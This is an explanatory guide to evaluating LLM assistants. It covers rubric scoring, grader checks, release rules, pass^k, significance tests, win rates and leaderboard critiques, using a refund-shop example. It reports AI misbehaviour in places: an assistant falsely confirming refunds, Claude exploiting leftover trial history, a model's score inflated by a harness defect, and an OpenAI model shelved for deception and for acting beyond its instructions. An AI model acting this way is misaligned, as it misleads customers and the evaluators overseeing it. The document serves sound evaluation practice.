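Some teams want a single score in which important criteria count for more. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations that tests how well a model replies. According to Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. A reply gets 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Points range from −10 to 10. A model judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is

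$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

A reply can score below zero, so *LiveMedBench* (2026), which uses a similar formula, limits each case's score to between 0 and 1.

The formula lets good points make up for bad ones. Suppose the shop awarded 5 points for stating the refund amount, 5 for giving a date and 2 for saying whom to contact, and deducted 8 for confirming a refund that doesn't exist. A reply that did all four would score (12 − 8)/12, or 33%. An honest reply that said "I couldn't issue the refund; please contact the refunds desk" would score 2/12, or 17%, half as much as the false one. A larger penalty would fix this example, but the team would have to foresee every such combination. Keeping serious errors out of the total and reporting them separately is safer.

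A total score can obscure how often an AI feature gives dangerous answers. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews for health searches. These AI-written summaries, which appear at the top of the search results, earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it.

Zheng and colleagues designed a measure to stop scattered partial successes from adding up to a respectable score. Each of their cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria, and a reply gets no credit unless it meets at least ten. Eleven models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored 17.8% to 32.9% on this measure. Much of that drop comes from how the measure assigns credit, which rises in equal steps from 1/21 for ten criteria to 21/21 for all 30. A reply that meets 15 criteria, half the total,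 scores 29% despite being well above the threshold. A lower score therefore doesn't show that many replies fell short of the minimum.

The threshold came from physicians' replies, which met only about ten of the 30 criteria on average. Long rubrics may therefore reward more thoroughness than even a competent professional usually provides. The shop should be wary of adding criteria just because a perfect reply would meet them.

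#### How HealthBench's grader was checked

To check GPT-4.1 as a grader, OpenAI compared its decisions with those of physicians on the same replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data as 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, usually two per case, on whether a reply met a criterion. For each label, "met" or "not met", an F1 score combines how often the grader is right when it uses the label with the share of true examples it finds. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the two F1 scores so that the rarer label counts equally. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, but a grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44.

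GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 random examples, where the model scored 0.707 against physicians and physicians scored 0.681 against one another. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves, but physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so this is a modest standard. The check also covered only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so it is weaker evidence about the criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation.

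Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies, and split on borderline ones. The choice of criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so better wording would probably help only a little. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while true medical uncertainty made no difference. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the variation had no identifiable cause. When two of the shop's staff disagree, they should check whether the case omits something, such as whether the kettle has come back, before rewriting the question. They may still have to drop some cases.

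A criterion can also be wrong, even if the judge applies it perfectly. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, with clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians set the points without a clear reason for ranking one item above another. The shop can avoid wrong criteria by linking each question to a line in its refund policy, and it can avoid most of the ranking problem by not using points.

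### Test when the assistant should not act

If every case in a suite calls for a refund, an assistant that refunds everyone who asks will pass them all. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested web search in its Claude chat app, because a model tested only on questions that need a search may learn to search for almost everything. The team therefore included some questions that called for a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

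The shop can build such pairs by changing one fact in the records and keeping the customer's message the same. In one variant of the kettle case, the warehouse has not yet received the return. The assistant should explain this, and the database check becomes "no refund on order 4127". In another, a colleague issued the refund on Friday, so the assistant should say when the money will arrive without issuing a second refund. Because the message is the same in all three cases, the assistant can pass them all only by looking at the records.

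The same applies to style. If every customer in the suite has received broken goods, the results won't show whether the assistant also apologizes to people who only want a copy of an invoice.

The team should report pass rates for the two kinds of case separately. The assistant that refunds everyone and one that never refunds anyone would both score 50% on an evenly balanced set, although their effects on customers and the shop's finances would be very different.

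### When the test itself is wrong

A trial can fail because the assistant did something better than the expected answer. In a flight-booking case from tau2-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, this gave the user a better solution but failed the test as written. Checking the final state of the records does not prevent this if the test's designer thought of only one acceptable state. Someone has to read the failed transcripts and ask the policy's owner whether the solution is allowed. If the airline would rather close the loophole, it needs to change the policy. Otherwise, the team should add the new solution to the accepted outcomes.

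Rejecting "96.12" was only one of the faults behind Opus 4.5's score of 42% on CORE-Bench. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could have reproduced their expected results exactly. Running a reference solution several times would have exposed the random tasks, because its results would have varied. A second person following the instructions might have noticed the ambiguities. Fixing the rounding problem required a grader that accepts small numerical differences. Anthropic also gave the model less restrictive software, so we can't tell from the rise to 95% how many of the 53 points came from faulty tests.

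Faults can also occur exactly at a limit. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that some tasks in one of its benchmarks asked agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that stopped at the stated target failed, while models that ignored it did better. Checking the grader with a score exactly at the target would have revealed the mismatch. If the shop allows refunds "up to $100", its suite should include a refund of exactly $100.

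All these faults made scores too low, and a team that investigates failures has a fair chance of finding them. Faults that make scores too high are easier to miss. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, published by Arize, which sells evaluation software, describes a test of AI data analysts by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic. A newer model appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points. Before reporting the gain, Buleandra read the transcripts and saw that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which restrict how many rows come back. This happened to avoid a defect in the *harness*, the software that runs the trials. Once Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared. Arize does not say how much remained.

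The undeserved points were in the newer model's passes, so reading only its failures would not have revealed the cause. When a score changes, the team needs to find the cases whose verdicts changed and compare the two versions' transcripts. After fixing a fault, it has to run both versions again, because scores from before and after the fix are not comparable.

A harness can also give a false result if it does not reset the records between trials. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of changes left by earlier trials. In the kettle case, a refund left over from the first trial would make a careful assistant fail the second, because it would correctly decline to pay again and its reply would not match what the case expects. An assistant that only claimed to have issued the refund would pass, because the database check would find the old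 one. To catch this, the team can run the case twice in a row, the second time with a dummy assistant that sends the reference reply and does nothing else. If the dummy passes, the harness is not resetting the records.

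## How many cases are needed, and when should a critical case block a release?

Suppose the shop has checked its tests and runs all 60 cases on a new version of the assistant. The old version passed 50 and the new one passes 53, raising the pass rate from 83% to 88%. The new version gets four more ordinary questions right, but it also tells one customer that a refund is on its way when no refund exists. Most customers would still prefer the old version if they knew about this error, even though the average improved. As with HealthBench's points, weighting such errors more heavily doesn't reliably solve the problem, so the team should keep critical cases out of the average and block the release if any of them fails.

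### Choosing the critical cases

Anthropic advises teams to prioritize the failures that affect users most. For the shop, that means asking how much harm one failure does (severity), whether anyone can undo the harm and will notice it in time (reversibility), and how many customers are likely to encounter the failure (exposure).

| Failure | Severity | Can the shop undo it? | Exposure | Critical? |
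|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms a refund that it never issued | High | Only if someone notices, and the customer has stopped checking | 2 of 100 random conversations | Yes |
| Gives out another customer's address | High | No | None seen yet | Yes |
| Applies the usual return window to sale items | High | Yes, by honouring the promise | 3 of 100 | No |
| Promises a refund but gives no date | Medium | Yes, with a second message | 8 of 100 | No |

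The leaked address is on the list even though nobody has seen it happen, because even one occurrence would be unacceptable. The missing date is common but easy to fix, so the team can count it in the ordinary pass rate. Exposure matters more for deciding how much testing a critical case needs.

### The release rule and its false alarms

Every critical case must pass in every trial, and a single failure blocks the release no matter how many ordinary cases the new version fixes. Ordinary cases may trade off against one another, so a version that fixes five and breaks one can be released. The team should write down this rule, and who may make exceptions to it, before seeing any results, because a release deadline makes it tempting to decide that a failed case wasn't critical after all.

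OpenAI stopped a far larger release because of test results in September 2026. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not quite meet its standard for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that observers had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help. Evidently the expected gains did not make up for the failures. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects to a private company making it alone. The shop can at least avoid leaving the decision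 to the engineers who built the new version, for example by giving the refunds manager a veto.

A rule that blocks a release when any critical case fails will sometimes do so by chance, because the assistant's output varies from run to run. Suppose each of ten critical cases passes 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the rule would block about four releases in ten even if nothing had changed. To have a 95% chance of passing all ten, the assistant would need a success rate of about 99.5% on each.

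These blocks may not be false alarms, though. If the assistant tells one in 20 customers with a failed refund that the money is on its way, the shop should stop the release, and the bigger problem is that the rule would let the assistant through in 60% of runs. A block is a false alarm when the grader misread a good reply or the test database timed out. Someone therefore has to read the transcript before anyone reruns the case. If the failure was genuine, a later pass doesn't cancel it. A team that reruns the suite until everything passes would get this assistant through within three attempts about 94% of the time.

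Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the model's "temperature" to stop the false alarms, unless the team means to study the model at that setting. Temperature controls how random the model's output is, and changing it can alter the model's behaviour, so the shop would be testing an assistant that its customers don't use. Lowering it can also make the scores less precise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

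### One success or every success

Two measures describe repeated trials of the same case. In Anthropic's guide, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

If each trial succeeds 75% of the time, the chance that at least one of three trials succeeds (pass@3) is 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 42%. With ten trials, the figures are almost 100% and about 6%. A programmer who can generate ten drafts and keep the one that works cares about pass@k. A customer of the shop gets one reply and can't tell whether it is a bad one, so pass^k is the better measure for critical cases. A team that reruns a failed suite until it passes has switched from pass^k to pass@k without deciding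 to.

The team has to calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results, because it can't be calculated from the suite's overall pass rate. If an assistant passes each case 75% of the time, its pass^3 for the suite is 42%. If another assistant always passes three quarters of the cases and never passes the rest, its overall pass rate is also 75%, but its pass^3 is 75%. The first assistant is unreliable on every case, while the second always fails the same cases, so an engineer can look for the faults behind them.

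For a single case, the shop can estimate pass^3 from more than three trials. If eight of ten trials succeed, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three trials contain only successes, so the estimate is 47%.

### What a clean run proves

Now suppose a critical case passes every time. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row, if the true failure rate is *r*, is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, the same formula that gave the chance of missing a rare failure in a sample of transcripts. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

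$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The statistician Hanley published it as the "rule of three" in 1983. A 1995 medical article, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends it to every surgeon, because a surgeon with no complications so far may wrongly conclude that an operation is safe.

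| Clean trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The bound for 30 clean trials is 9.5%. The Wilson interval for 30 passes out of 30 gave a slightly higher limit, 11.4%, because it also accounts for error in the other direction.

Even after 20 clean trials, one customer in seven could still be getting the bad reply. The failure rate the shop can accept depends on how many customers ask about refunds. If 5,000 ask each month, a 1% failure rate means 50 false confirmations. To show that the rate is below one in 5,000, the shop would need about 15,000 clean trials, more than any small suite will provide. For a failure this serious, it would be better to add ordinary software that holds back any message confirming a refund unless the refund is on record. The critical case then tests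 whether that software works.

The bound also applies only to the cases the team repeated. If the shop runs the kettle case 299 times without a failure, it has good evidence about a customer with that message and those records, but very little about one who paid half by gift card. Three hundred clean trials spread evenly over ten critical cases put the average failure rate across the ten below 1%, but with 30 trials each, any single case could still fail up to 9.5% of the time. To bound the failure rate across all refund conversations, the team has to test different conversations picked at random from real ones. It chose the critical cases because they are dangerous, so they work as a checklist, and passing all ten doesn't show how often the assistant is safe.

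Several trials can also fail for the same reason. Anthropic gives the example of trials that fail because the test computer has run out of memory. Counting that one event as several separate failures would make the result look much more certain than it is.

#### Fitting the listed cases

When a short list of cases can block a release, engineers have a reason to make those particular cases pass. If the kettle case blocks a release, the quickest fix may be to add a sentence about broken kettles to the prompt. The case would then pass all 299 runs, but the feature would still give false confirmations to customers with broken toasters.

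The shop can make this harder by keeping the success condition fixed and changing the details at each release, such as the product, the amount, the order number and the customer's wording. A colleague can also keep a few critical cases that the engineers never see. If the assistant passes the known cases and fails the hidden ones, the team has probably fixed those known cases without fixing the underlying fault. Changing the details makes versions somewhat harder to compare, because a new version may fail on a variant that was never tried on the old one, so the old version has to run on the new variants too.

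### Comparing two versions

For the ordinary cases, the team usually wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Suppose the old version passes 20 of the 30 ordinary questions (67%) and the new version passes 24 (80%). Both versions answered the same questions, so the team can compare their results on each one.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 19 | 1 |
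| Old version fails | 5 | 5 |

The new version fixed five cases and broke one. If the change had made no real difference, each of those six cases would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Six tosses have 64 equally likely results, and 14 of them are at least as lopsided as five to one, in either direction. The two-sided *p*-value, the chance of a result at least this uneven when there is no real difference, is therefore 14/64, or about 0.22. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and in Python `binomtest(5, 6).pvalue` returns the *p*-value.

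A rise of 13 percentage points, with five fixes, could therefore easily be due to chance. The 24 cases that didn't change don't affect the calculation. Six fixes and no breaks would have given 0.03, which would have been enough.

Arawjo (2026) used simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* to find which methods work best with 15 to 100 cases. For this comparison, Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. This version is less cautious, but the p-value here is 0.125, which is still not convincing.

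A *p*-value doesn't indicate how large the difference might be. For that, Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one to the number of fixed cases *b*, one to the number of broken cases *c*, and two to the number of cases *n*:

$$\tilde b = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \quad \tilde c = \frac{c+1}{n+2}, \qquad (\tilde b - \tilde c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b + \tilde c - (\tilde b - \tilde c)^2}{n+2}}$$

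For the shop, the interval runs from about −4 to +29 percentage points, so the new version could be slightly worse than the old one or much better. Releasing it is sensible if it passes the critical cases and the team had good reasons for the change, but the interval is too wide to justify telling the owner that the assistant has improved by 13 points.

Some evaluation guides suggest the bootstrap instead, which repeatedly draws new samples from the team's results and measures how much the score changes. Arawjo warns strongly against it below 100 cases. On paired pass/fail results, none of the bootstrap methods produced 95% intervals that contained the true difference 95% of the time, even with 100 cases. The Bonett–Price interval also had a better worst case than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for paired results. Arawjo's free Python package, evalstats, chooses among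 these methods automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

Pairing the results case by case makes the comparison more precise because it removes the effect of some questions being hard for both versions. Miller calls this gain in precision "free". With the shop's numbers, Miller's standard formulas give a margin of error of 22.5 points if the team treats the two pass rates as unrelated, and 15.5 points if it compares case by case.

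The more versions a team compares, the more likely it is that one will look better by luck. Arawjo mentions a team choosing among eight models and five prompts, which makes 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs. Even with only 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05. Arawjo's package widens its intervals to allow for this. A small team can also use the suite to pick one version, then compare only that version with the old one on new cases.

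### Are 20 to 50 cases enough?

Anthropic's reason for starting with 20 to 50 cases is that early changes to a feature often have large, obvious effects, so a small sample will reveal them. The guide adds that mature agents may need larger and harder suites. Miller, who also works at Anthropic, suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The two recommendations differ so much mainly because they concern effects of very different size, as Miller's formula for the number of cases makes clear:

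$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here *δ* is the smallest difference the team wants to detect, and *K* is the number of trials per case. *ω*² is the variance, from case to case, of the gap between the two versions' true success rates, and *σ*² is the variance from random output. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the first bracket is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.8. Because *δ* is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many cases.

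In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions, even with no random variation in the answers. Another of Miller's examples allows for random output. It assumes that the success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. The same assumptions give these figures for suites of other sizes:

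| Cases | Smallest difference detectable with 1 trial per case | With 10 trials per case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 points | 24 points |
| 50 | 26 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 11 points |
| 200 | 13 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 3 points |

The figures in the top rows are rough, because the formula relies on the same large-sample approximation that fails in small suites. They are also somewhat pessimistic for the shop, since two versions of one assistant that differ by a sentence in the prompt will mostly fail on the same questions. Still, they show that Anthropic's advice works for detecting large changes. Twenty cases would have been plenty when Nurture Boss raised its assistant's success with dates from 33% to 95%, but a suite of 50 will usually miss a five-point gain or loss.

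Extra trials take less work than extra cases because nobody has to write anything new. Under Miller's assumptions, going from one trial per case to two reduces the variance of a single version's score by a third, and four trials reduce it by half. But no number of trials can remove more than two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from which cases the team wrote. The team should average the trials within each case before calculating the interval, because treating 30 cases with ten trials each as 300 independent results would make it far too narrow.

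*AI Evals* recommends basing the number of cases on coverage instead. Every important workflow and every known failure should have cases, and the suite should stay cheap enough to run often. Teams that build sets this way often end up with 100 cases or more. For the shop, this seems the better guide at first, since missing a kind of case is a bigger risk than having a wide interval. The calculation above then helps decide which claims the suite can support.

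### Related cases count for less

All of these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Suppose the shop's 30 ordinary questions cover only ten situations, each worded three ways. Statisticians call each group of three a cluster. An assistant that misunderstands the gift-card policy will probably fail all three gift-card questions, so the second and third add little information.

Miller measured the effect on public benchmarks. The standard error is the typical distance between an observed score and the true one. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text, it was three times as large after Miller allowed for the clusters. On MGSM, where the same 250 mathematics questions appear in several languages, it was nearly twice as large, and on a school reading test, RACE-H, only a tenth larger. The size of the correction depends on how similar the results are within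 a cluster. For clusters of *m* cases each, with a correlation *ρ* between results in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With three wordings of each question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so the shop's 30 questions provide as much information as 15 independent ones. If the three wordings always passed or failed together, the 30 questions would provide only as much information as 10 independent ones.

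Even this correction falls short for small suites. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that, with little data, the corrected intervals still missed the true rate too often. They recommend a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own difficulty. A team without a statistician can instead give each situation a single verdict, passing it only if every wording passes, and analyse ten situations instead of 30 questions. This is cruder and loses some information, but it prevents the worst mistake. If the five cases that the new version fixed came from only two situations, and the one it broke came from a third, the comparison was two against one, which is no evidence of improvement.

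### Seeking improvement and guarding against regressions

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of suite. A *capability* suite tests things the feature can't yet do well, so its pass rate should start low. A *regression* suite tests things the feature already does, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop suggests that something has broken. Descript, the video-editing company, runs the two separately. Once a feature reliably passes a capability case, that case can move to the regression suite.

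*AI Evals* warns that a team passing 100% of its tests probably isn't challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful. This is good advice for a capability suite, but a 70% pass rate would be alarming on the shop's critical cases, which belong permanently in the regression suite.

As a regression suite grows, occasional failures become normal. If 100 cases each pass 99% of the time, all of them pass in only 37% of runs. A single failure in an ordinary case is therefore a reason to rerun it. Suppose the shop reruns the failed case 20 times on each version, and the old version passes every time while the new one passes 14 times. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups of trials), so the new version has very likely broken something. The calculation must leave out the original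 failure, because it is the reason the team chose this case to rerun.

A case that never passes may be impossible. According to Anthropic, when the best models fail a case in every one of many trials, the cause is more often a broken test than an incapable agent. Checking the test against the reference solution is the quickest way to find out.

A capability suite stops being useful when the feature passes every solvable case, which evaluators call saturation. It loses its power to detect improvement well before that. If the old version passes 26 of 30 questions, a flawless new version can fix only four, and four fixes with no new failures give an exact *p*-value of 0.125. A suite with fewer than six failures left cannot show a significant improvement by that test.

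Saturation can mislead a team about what to buy as well as what to release. According to Anthropic, Qodo, a code-review startup, was unimpressed at first by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the new model's gains were in longer and more complex work. Qodo then built new tests in which the model worked as an agent, and saw the progress much more clearly. The shop would be in the same position if its 30 questions all had one-message answers and it was considering a model better at sorting out an order with two deliveries, one return and a part refund. It would need to write cases like that to tell whether the better model was worth paying for.

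## What does a win rate tell you, and how is it computed?

Suppose an engineer rewrites the prompt to make the assistant's replies clearer. With either prompt, the assistant tells the customer with the broken kettle that $40 will arrive by 9 March, so both versions pass, and the suite can't show whether the rewrite helped. A pairwise comparison can show this, because a grader reads both versions' replies to the same message and picks the better one. The *win rate* is the share of these comparisons in which the grader picks the new version's reply.

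### Setting up a fair comparison

Both versions need the same input, including the customer's message, the order records and the policy. In a longer conversation, the inputs stay the same only until the first reply, because the customer then responds to a different message from each version. The team can compare whole conversations, or take a real conversation up to some point and have each version write the next reply.

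The grader shouldn't know which version wrote which reply, and removing the labels may not be enough. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare unlabelled work by AI models and people, and warned that style could still reveal the author. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. At the shop, the engineer who wrote the new prompt would probably recognize its replies, so someone else should grade them.

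The order of the replies matters too, because some graders favour whichever reply they read first. Suppose two equally good versions answer 60 questions. On 40 of them one reply is clearly better, and each version wins 20. On the other 20 the replies are nearly identical, and a model judge picks the first one. The new version then wins 67% of the comparisons if its reply always comes first, and 33% if it always comes second.

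In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan recommends running the judge twice, with the order of the replies swapped, and counting a tie if the verdict flips. In the example, the 20 close questions become ties and neither version has an advantage. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of order depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two replies, which fits Yan's view that a flip often means the replies are too similar to separate. The team should still count flips separately from ties the judge declared, since many flips may mean that the judge is unreliable.

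Human graders who see the same pair twice will remember their first verdict, so it is simpler to show them each pair once and put each version first in half of the pairs.

Yan also advises letting graders declare a tie. If they must pick a winner between two nearly identical replies, their choices add noise, and the team never learns that the difference was negligible.

### Is choosing easier than scoring?

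A grader who scores replies from 1 to 5 has to remember what a 4 means and apply it consistently. Choosing the better of two replies is easier because the grader only has to notice how they differ. A strict grader and a lenient one can agree on which reply is better even if they would give it different scores. Yan therefore recommends pass or fail for objective criteria, and win, lose or tie for subjective ones, such as which of two summaries is more concise. This advice comes from experience, not from an experiment.

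Experts can still disagree when they only have to choose between two pieces of work. In GDPval, two professionals judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time, although a comparison took them over an hour on average. The physicians who checked HealthBench's grader answered yes-or-no questions about single replies and agreed on 77.5% of cases. The work and the questions were different, so these figures don't show that yes-or-no questions are easier.

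When a grader compares two replies side by side, the order can affect the verdict, and differences in length or layout are more noticeable. A narrow question helps with some of these problems. For example, "Which reply explains more clearly when the money will arrive?" leaves less to the grader's taste than "Which reply is better?"

The shop can use its own replies to test whether comparison works better than scoring. Two staff members each choose the better reply in the same 30 pairs, and a week later they each score those 60 replies from 1 to 5. The team then uses the scores to work out which reply in each pair each person rated higher. If the two people agree more often in their direct choices than in the choices implied by their scores, comparison is the better method for them.

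### From 60 verdicts to a win rate

Suppose the shop compares two versions on 60 questions. The new version wins 33, loses 21 and ties 6. The win rate depends on how the team handles ties.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only wins | 33/60 | 55% | 35% |
| Count each tie as half a win | (33 + 3)/60 | 60% | 40% |
| Leave ties out | 33/54 | 61% | 39% |
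| Count wins and ties together | (33 + 6)/60 | 65% | 45% |

Counting ties as half a win makes the two versions' rates add up to 100%, so 50% always means they are level. Counting ties as full wins gives higher rates, and two identical versions that tied on every question would each score 100%. A published win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of ties.

The new version's 60% could easily be luck. The *sign test* leaves out ties, which favour neither version, and treats the 54 decisive pairs as coin tosses. If graders had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 21, in either direction, would occur about 13% of the time (`binomtest(33, 54).pvalue` in Python). The exact McNemar test uses the same calculation, with fixed and broken cases instead of wins and losses. The new version would have needed 35 wins out of 54 for a *p*-value below 0.05. The Wilson interval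 for its share of decisive pairs runs from 48% to 73%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference *p* with this test, the team needs roughly this many decisive pairs:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

| True preference for the new version | Decisive pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

If one comparison in ten is a tie, you need about 216 questions to get 194 decisive pairs. With only 54 decisive pairs, the shop had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a true 60% preference, so the unconvincing result is only weak evidence that the versions are equal. Running the judge in both orders doesn't double the sample, because both verdicts concern the same question.

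### Rating several versions

Five versions form ten pairs, and ten win rates are hard to turn into a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each version a single rating instead.

The model rests on the assumption that odds multiply. If graders prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 2 (60%), and B to C at 3 to 2, then they should prefer A to C at 9 to 4, or 69%. When odds behave like this, we can give one version a strength of 1 and every other version a strength *s* equal to its odds of beating that one. The odds for any pair are then the ratio of the two strengths, so the probability that version *i* beats version *j* is

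$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess players, on which

$$R_i - R_j = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{s_i}{s_j}$$

A 60% preference means odds of 1.5, which corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points. A 70% preference corresponds to 147 points and 80% to 241. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 1,000 to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. A rating of 1,500 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the other versions' ratings.

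Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the actual verdicts most probable. Not every pair has to be compared directly, because A's and C's results against B can be used to estimate how A would do against C. But this estimate can be badly wrong if preferences are circular.

Suppose a third of the graders rank three versions A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of graders then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If every pair is compared equally often, all three versions get the same rating, and the model predicts a 50% win rate for each pair when one version actually wins 67% of the time. If nobody compares A with C, the model rates A 120 points above B and B 120 points above C. It then predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, but A would win 33% of the time.

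The team can detect this by comparing the predicted win rate for each pair with the observed one. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the team should publish the win rate for each pair and find out what each group of graders wants.

### Chatbot Arena and its critics

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, made these ratings famous. A visitor types a message, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a Bradley-Terry leaderboard. Visitors bring their own questions, so the test changes as people use AI differently. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular there, meaning they do well on the leaderboard but are not as good elsewhere.

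*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons involving 243 models and found that the Arena let a few large developers test many unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

Part of such a gain is luck. If ten variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. The rest of the gain reflects real differences between the variants, at least in what the Arena's voters like.

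Singh and colleagues also found that developers received very unequal amounts of Arena data. Google and OpenAI got an estimated 19.2% and 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together got 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment didn't measure how much any developer gained on the live leaderboard.

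The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, mostly without announcing it. Voters no longer compare these retired models with new ones, so the ratings depend more heavily on the assumption that odds multiply.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They asked the Arena to ban score withdrawals, limit private variants (to three at a time, for example), choose models for comparison more fairly, retire open and closed models at equal rates, and list every model it removes.

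The Arena's organizers disputed the paper. They replied that any developer could submit models for testing before release, so developers that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also said they published scores only for models that were later released. Votes cast after release do correct a lucky score, if votes from the private test don't count. But they don't remove the advantage of having learned what voters like, and equal permission to test is worth more to a company that can afford to build 27 variants. The reply therefore addresses the charge of inflated scores better than the charge of unequal access.

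An engineer at the shop who tries ten prompts and reports only the best win rate makes the same mistake on a small scale.

### Correcting for length and style

Voters and model judges often prefer longer answers, so a developer can raise a win rate by making a model wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on AlpacaEval 2. In that benchmark, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

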